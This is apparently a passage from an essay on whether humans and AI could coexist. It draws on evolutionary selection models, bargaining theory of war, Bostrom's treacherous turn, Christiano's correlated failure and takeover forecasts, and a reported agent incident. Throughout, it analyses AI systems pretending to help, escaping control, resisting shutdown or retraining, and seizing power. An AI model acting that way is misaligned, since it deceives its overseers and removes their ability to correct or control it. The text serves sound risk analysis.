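Even lasting alignment may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to humans. If these effects can grow without limit, humans need

required aligned share = harm / (benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of equal amounts of aligned and self-directed activity. If the two are equal, half of all AI activity has to be aligned. In the table, perfect targeting produces a share of only 31% when AI's own restoration ability is 20% of the humans'. Selection would preserve that much helpful behaviour indefinitely. But if AI could also outgrow humans without their support, the human population would eventually fall towards zero.

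An AI population that can't restore itself at all is limited by its dependence on humans. As humans decline, they can repair less, so each failure does more damage to AI. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, and humans recovered until AI grew back. Humans would lose this protection as AI stopped needing them for repairs.

Two other simulations used the same settings and starting numbers, and differed only in when failures happened. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI's growth enough for humans to increase their numbers and their ability to restore it. The aligned share passed the required 32% in the fourth human generation, and both populations kept growing. In the other, with one failure in the first generation, AI grew too fast, the aligned share fell to zero and humans declined. Humans reached the required share within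 ten generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures.

Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 random combinations of settings, assuming no rewards and no self-repair. Selection produced enough alignment in 2.4% of them. Widening or shifting the range of any one setting in a favourable direction raised this share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing four together raised it to 99.7%. Keeping the original ranges but adding rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal growth raised it to 36.4%. These percentages aren't estimates of humanity's chances, because nobody knows how likely the settings are.

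### Control while it lasts

For now, people don't have to rely on natural selection, since they can refuse to deploy or copy AI that behaves badly. Lo and Zhao find that both weak and very strong penalties can fail. In their example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and inspectors judge wrongly 10% of the time. Instances that genuinely help grow fastest only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a suspect's growth. If the penalty is smaller, instances that ignore people grow fastest, and if it is larger, mistaken verdicts slow honest systems so much that those pretending to help grow faster.

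Once people lose control over copying, the alignment they enforced can fade, but this may take a very long time. Lo and Zhao simulated three AI populations made highly aligned by penalties and rewards, with 50 AI generations to each human one. On average, at least 87% of activity was still aligned during the first human generation after control ended. In the long run the aligned shares would be 48%, 20% and 38%, but getting close to them typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or 300 to 1,350 years. In the population heading for 20%, the aligned share would end up below the third that its humans needed, but people would have had good reason to feel safe for generations.

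The change would be much faster if people restored and rewarded AI regardless of its behaviour. If helping reduced fitness by 5% and failures were rare, a fully aligned lineage would shrink by about 92% relative to a self-directed one within one human generation.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever grows fastest, although their own simulations show long delays. They also assume that instances in a lineage act independently. If all of them acted together, a lineage could no longer hedge by mixing behaviours, and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. The model leaves out production, markets and political institutions, as well as AI that understands how people select it and plans accordingly.

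### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is more pessimistic about selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that selection needs only three things: AI systems that differ from one another, new versions that resemble earlier ones, and some kinds that spread faster than others. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own kind at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything.

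Competition between companies could favour AI systems that break the law undetected or are hard to switch off. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Rivals may then copy it. A system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business depends on it every hour, will also outlast one that is easy to replace.

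Hendrycks considers whether the forces that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but he thinks this would protect people only while they had something to offer AI. Many animals also help their relatives, but the same tendency would lead AI systems to favour one another. He also doesn't rely on AI being more moral if it is more intelligent. That would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and AI acts on them.

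In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness loses its advantage as AI comes to need people less, much as Hendrycks expects. But selfish systems don't have to win in the model while people control something AI needs and can tell which systems deserve it. Hendrycks himself thinks incentives and institutions could counteract selection, though none of his remedies is certain to work.

The two accounts differ most on speed. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that rewrite themselves, going through many generations in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. In Lo and Zhao's account, each generation lasts months, so an 80-year life would span between 80 and 320. At Hendrycks's pace, a change that takes 600 AI generations could be over in a day. The slower figure fits present practice better, because companies still train and release models over weeks or months. It would no longer fit once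 AI systems could modify and deploy their successors without waiting for people.

His historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He points out that AI moved from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, to neural networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks performed better. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up a safety feature, but not that the successful systems were more selfish.

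### Whether designed and owned systems evolve

Unlike microbes, AI systems have designers and owners. A company decides what to train its model for, can correct faults before release and can switch the model off, so natural selection might not seem to apply to AI at all.

Hendrycks argues that design and selection can operate together. Engineers planned every feature of Internet Explorer and Google Chrome, but Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and competitors copied Chrome. *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes how researchers apply Lotka and Volterra's equations to technologies that replace one another. The equations require only that one competitor's success reduces the other's growth.

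The objection is stronger when it concerns who does the selecting. Farmers have bred animals for usefulness for thousands of years, and AI customers also choose what suits them. Such selection favours systems that people find useful, but it can also favour those that only seem useful. Owners and governments can also control AI's carrying capacity, for example by limiting chips or electricity. In the equations, a permanent limit on *L* could keep the two populations level, but it would have to hold everywhere. Like ownership, such a limit would do little for people who own no AI unless those who set it wanted to protect them.

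### Whether trade changes the result

Unlike paramecia that eat the same bacteria, people and AI systems can trade to their mutual benefit. AI might design better crops or cheaper power stations, so that the world could support more people. Mühlbauer and colleagues explain that Lotka and Volterra's equations can represent such mutual benefit if each population has a positive effect on the other. In the form used here, *a* and *b* would be negative. Trade could then make each population larger than it would be alone.

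The equations are unreliable for this case because strong mutual benefits can make both populations grow without limit. They also assume that each additional individual has the same effect. Mühlbauer and colleagues couldn't fit them to a well-known experiment with predatory mites and their prey, possibly because the mites' effects on each other changed with time or crowding. The balance between trade and competition could change similarly as AI grew.

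Suppose trade with AI lets the world support 50% more people, however many AI systems there are, and each system uses 1% as much land and energy as a person. Ten AI systems for every person the world could originally support would use up 10% of the original room, leaving the world able to support 40% more people than before. At a ratio of 50, the gain and the loss cancel out, and at 150 no room is left for people. If the AI population doubled every year, the ratio would take more than five and a half years to rise from 1 to 50, and people would be better off than without AI throughout that time. It would reach 150 only 19 months later.

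Limits on AI's use of land and energy, like those Noah Smith favours for data centres, would matter most in those 19 months. They would be much easier to introduce earlier, but people would still be gaining from every year of growth at that point.

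## Whether near-equal power would hold or end in a sudden break

People who saw AI gaining power each year would have a reason to limit it while they still could, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to act first. Political scientists have long studied the same problem between countries of similar strength when one is getting stronger. In their theory, peace depends heavily on how fast the balance of power changes.

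### Why a deal normally beats fighting

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Suppose humans and AI systems are competing for a pot of resources, a war would destroy 20% of it, and AI has a 30% chance of winning the rest. AI can then expect 24% of the pot from a war (30% of the remaining 80%), and humans can expect 56%. Both would do better with any division that gives AI more than 24% and humans more than 56%, which is possible because avoiding war preserves the other 20%.

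Fearon finds two reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength. If both sides in the example thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56%, and their demands would total at least 112%. The second is that the sides may not trust each other to keep to a deal.

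Some disputes are over things that nobody can divide, such as who controls an AI system's off switch. Powell (2006) points out that the two sides could still draw lots, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning a war. Each side would then have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so the main obstacle is again a lack of trust.

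### When the rising side can't keep its promise

Powell gives an exact condition for a shift in power to make fighting unavoidable. If side 1 is getting stronger and side 2 is getting weaker, they can't avoid a fight when

δ*M*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

*B* is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each side could expect to get by fighting. The discount factor δ measures patience, so at 0.95, next year's gains count for 95% as much as this year's. The left-hand side is roughly how much strength the rising side is about to gain, and the right-hand side is what a war would waste.

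In the example, suppose AI's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%, with δ at 0.95 and *B* at 100. *M*₁ starts at 24 and *M*₂ at 56, so the right-hand side is 20. If the whole rise takes one year, *M*₁ will be 56 next year and the left-hand side is 0.95 × 56 − 24, or about 29, so humans would attack at once. If the rise takes ten years, AI's chance next year is only 34%, the left-hand side is about 2, and the condition doesn't hold.

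In the fast case, humans have reason to attack even if no one is aggressive or mistaken. They can expect 56 by fighting now. After the shift, AI could secure 56 by fighting, so humans can't count on more than 44 from then on, whatever AI has promised. AI could give up everything during the year of the shift, but that year is worth only 5. The best offer humans could believe is therefore about 47, which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

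| Time for AI's chance to rise from 30% to 70% | Best offer AI could keep | What humans expect from fighting now | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 | 56 | No |
| 3 years | 52 | 56 | No |
| 5 years | 57 | 56 | Barely |
| 10 years | 66 | 56 | Yes |

The inequality is limited because it covers only one year ahead. It never holds during a steady three-year rise, yet humans would still rather fight at the start. Greater patience makes a deal harder, because whatever AI gives up during the shift matters less compared with the long future that follows. With δ at 0.99, the rise would have to take about 24 years for a deal to work.

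### Applying the theory to humans and AI

Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason about what people will do, and have goals that conflict with people's. They wouldn't need their own government to fight a war. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems could fight one from inside existing countries if they could coordinate well enough.

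Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about who would win a war. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and there are no past wars between the two to learn from. People may also be overconfident, and those who think of AI as a tool that will always obey see nothing to bargain about.

The balance of power could also change quickly. AI becomes more capable as developers add data and compute, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI that improves AI could speed this up. Goldstein compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from gaining a weapon that would have changed the regional balance. Some deals that humans and AI might want would themselves shift power. AI would become stronger if it gained a limited right to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted a reliable off switch. The side that gained power could then demand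 more.

A war between humans and AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians and avoid certain weapons because each side has something similar to lose. AI might have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return. Its data centres may also be in human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI's capabilities better, capping their growth and letting AI take part in democratic institutions. He also considers giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that any conflict would have a border. A cap on growth seems the most useful of these because it directly limits the shift in power in Powell's inequality. A separate territory might increase that shift by giving AI a secure base from which to grow stronger.

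One reader of the online introduction to Goldstein's paper objected that AI vastly more capable than people would be like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein excludes such AI from his analysis, comparing it to a person stepping on an anthill. His theory therefore applies only until AI becomes that capable. If AI passes through the human range in a year or two, there may be little time for bargaining.

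The theory also treats humans as a single side, although countries would be watching each other as well as AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries and finds a significant risk that one would attack another that was about to build superintelligence. A period of parity between humans and AI could therefore end in a war that one country started against another.

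### Property and contracts as a peace settlement

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AI towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match the owner's, the owner has good reason to retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would back that decision. An AI system that expected this would have little to lose by resisting. The table shows their model, in which only the order of the payoffs matters.

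| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking includes shutting down or retraining an AI system. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst. Giving it a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either. Humans would lose about as much from such a right as AI would gain, so AI would have little reason to believe that humans would keep respecting it.

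Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the courts might not survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

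That calculation values future exchanges as much as present ones and assumes that trade continues. If each exchange counted for 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 5,000, no more than an attack. A 0.06% chance of trade ending after each exchange would have the same effect. With one exchange a day, trade would still be better than attacking if the two sides discounted the future by less than about 20% a year. With one exchange a year, almost any impatience or distrust would make attacking more attractive.

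Even when trade is worth more than conflict, peace isn't guaranteed, because each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI is weak enough for people to control. Giving up something they could have taken would make people's intention to cooperate more believable.

Rights could also make AI more dangerous by letting it buy the compute and influence it needs to stop depending on people. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI improving itself without human oversight, with penalties based on how much power the AI could gain from a violation. They also want people to keep some means of harming an AI system that attacks them. An unreliable off switch or a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency might be enough. They accept that none of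 this would restrain an AI system so powerful that it risked nothing by attacking and gained nothing from trade.

The proposal has another drawback if the aim is to avoid marginalisation as well as war. People might keep their influence after losing their wages because they would own the machines. If AI systems owned property, part of the income from those machines would go to them instead, and their share could grow through peaceful trade. Salib and Goldstein's settlement might therefore make people safer but take away some of the influence that ownership would otherwise give them.

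### Decisive advantage and the treacherous turn

Bargaining matters less when one side can win quickly and with little destruction. If AI had a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1% of the resources, it could expect 98% of the total by fighting. Humans could bargain for at most 2%. A side that strong would have a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

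Whether anyone gains such a lead depends on how far ahead in time the leader is and how fast AI improves. A project six months ahead of the next one is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Rivals can shrink the gap by stealing models or training on their outputs, which is one reason to expect several systems at a similar level. But copying takes time, and a fast enough takeoff could be over before the copies were ready.

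Bostrom also described a treacherous turn. An AI system with aims that people would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people could shut it down. That reason disappears once it is strong enough to win. Passing a safety test is therefore weak evidence of what the system would do with more power, and it is no evidence of whether the system is safe or deceptive if both kinds would pass every test.

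In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a turn would kill everyone. Developers grow AI through training instead of designing each part, so they can't choose exactly what it will want. An AI far more intelligent than people would probably want something that left no room for them, and it would win any conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one real attempt at controlling such a system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

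Their argument depends most on whether methods that work on weaker systems would keep working on stronger ones. If developers can find and correct bad aims in a series of gradually improving models, they get many attempts before any model is able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no earlier test would cover the first system able to take over, because no earlier system would have had that ability.

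Incidents in 2026 give both sides some support. AI agents acted against their instructions several times, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. People caught them, which suggests that AI systems often misbehave before they are capable enough to get away with it. Developers can study such cases and change how they train models. But any agents that escaped detection would be missing from this record, and training that punishes detected misconduct may also teach a model to hide it better.

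### How many systems could fail together

The second half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a failure in which no single AI system needs a decisive advantage. Developers train AI by selecting behaviour that scores well, and some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. These systems would usually be helpful, because being useful is a good way to gain influence while people are in charge. Over the years they would run more and more of the economy, often without any contact with one another.

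Christiano expects the break to come during a crisis such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. Even if the handover to AI takes decades, people could lose control within days. A few automated systems fail, which disturbs the conditions in which others operate, so more of them begin to behave in ways nobody tested. Influence-seeking systems then have less to gain from pleasing people and more to gain from controlling whatever survives the crisis. People may be unable to restore order because they have forgotten how to run things without AI.

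Christiano calls this a correlated failure, meaning that many systems fail at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure are especially exposed to it. Suppose a society has 20 essential services, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and can cope with up to five failures at once. If the services fail independently, the chance of six or more failures in a year is about 1 in 3,000. If they all run on one model and fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. Both cases average one failure a year, so the higher risk doesn't show up in the average.

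Small failures would normally serve as a warning. Christiano worries that people might become so good at fixing them that they never experience a medium-sized one, and so never find the will to adopt a real solution. That worry applies to organisations that measure safety by counting incidents. They could learn more by deliberately switching off an AI system to see whether people can still do its work.

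Correlated failure explains permanent marginalisation less completely than a deliberate seizure does. Societies have recovered from wars and disasters that destroyed much of what they depended on, and AI systems that broke down in a crisis might be unable to run anything afterwards. Marginalisation would be hard to reverse only if people had lost the skills to rebuild, or if enough AI systems kept working and resisted them.

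Such a loss would also be hard to date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the point at which AI is visibly in charge. People could pass the first point gradually, without noticing, and find out when they reach the second.

### Christiano's forecast for 2027 and the replies

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

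The table compares his figures with those of Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | about 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | about 1 in 3 |
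| Christiano | AI takeover within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps | near 50% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | about 20% |

Only Christiano's second figure assumes that nobody slows down, so the 30% you get by dividing his first figure by his second isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. He put the one-year risk at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

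Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's evidence included METR's finding on Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano's main near-term fear is that automated AI research will speed up until people can no longer control the systems it produces. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario as a far larger version of the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents would gain control of the company that made them, spread across the internet in billions of copies, and overthrow the US government.

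Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal its methods and overtake it. He admits that few people share this view.

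Erdil takes the possibility of a sudden change seriously but expects a slower one, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 calls for a plan. They disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people they outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem kind. The possibility of a treacherous turn makes this apparent kindness weaker evidence, but not worthless, because present systems are often poor at hiding what they do.

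Other sceptics doubt that AI is as useful as the forecasts imply. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day reports seeing nothing like the claimed gains. Patel agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. The reader's experience is evidence against rapid change in ordinary offices, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, where the companies test their newest models first.

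Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control of the future in 2027 but probably won't. He warns against plans that work only if the decisive events come that year, and against plans that assume they won't.

Because AI still needs human labour, human extinction within a year is much less likely than the 10% Christiano gives for takeover. Takeover remains possible because, as Cotra argued, AI could seize and keep power while people still did key physical work. Christiano's estimate is an informed judgement rather than the output of a model, and it depends heavily on how much anyone can infer about the next year from a single year of unusually fast research.

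### What could make parity last

Rivalry between AI systems could give people more influence than their own strength would. If two AI factions each held 45% of all power and humans held 10%, whichever faction won human support would have a majority. People would lose this influence if one faction grew to 55% and no longer needed their support, or if the factions agreed to divide the human share between them. To make it harder for AI systems to unite, Goldstein suggests building them on different designs and giving each a strong attachment to an existing country, but companies are training similar models on similar data.

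Mutual dependence is easier to express in Powell's terms, because it raises the cost of war. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, fighting becomes unavoidable when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything that a war would destroy.

| Share a war would destroy | Rise in AI's chance of winning that rules out a deal |
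|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| A third | 50 points |
| Half | none |

If both sides would lose half of everything in a war, including the trade they would have had, then no shift in power makes fighting worthwhile. That could describe a world in which AI needs people to build its chips and people need AI to grow their food. But as robots learned the remaining jobs, AI would lose less from a war, even though people might lose as much as before. The formula uses the same *d* for both sides, so it is too optimistic once their dependence becomes one-sided.

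Verifiable agreements would help most with the first of Fearon's problems, since sides that can inspect each other are less likely to disagree about who would win. They don't solve the second problem by themselves, because Powell's result holds even when each side knows everything about the other. Inspections also have to lead to action before the shift is complete. If AI's chance of winning were rising by 40 percentage points a year, yearly inspectors would find the shift already over, while monthly inspectors would find a change of about three points.

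People could also slow the shift, and for now they can do so without AI's consent. A cap on capabilities, or one of the delays proposed in late 2026, would give each side more to offer while the balance changed. Countries would still have to trust one another to keep to the limit. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

The pace of AI's gains would determine how long any parity in power lasted. If the ratio of AI to human power is between 1:10 and 10:1, AI's chance of winning a conflict is between 9% and 91%. If that chance rose by 4 percentage points a year, AI would take about 20 years to cross the range, long enough to test an agreement and repair it. At 40 points a year, it would take about two years, and the weaker side would have reason to attack near the start.
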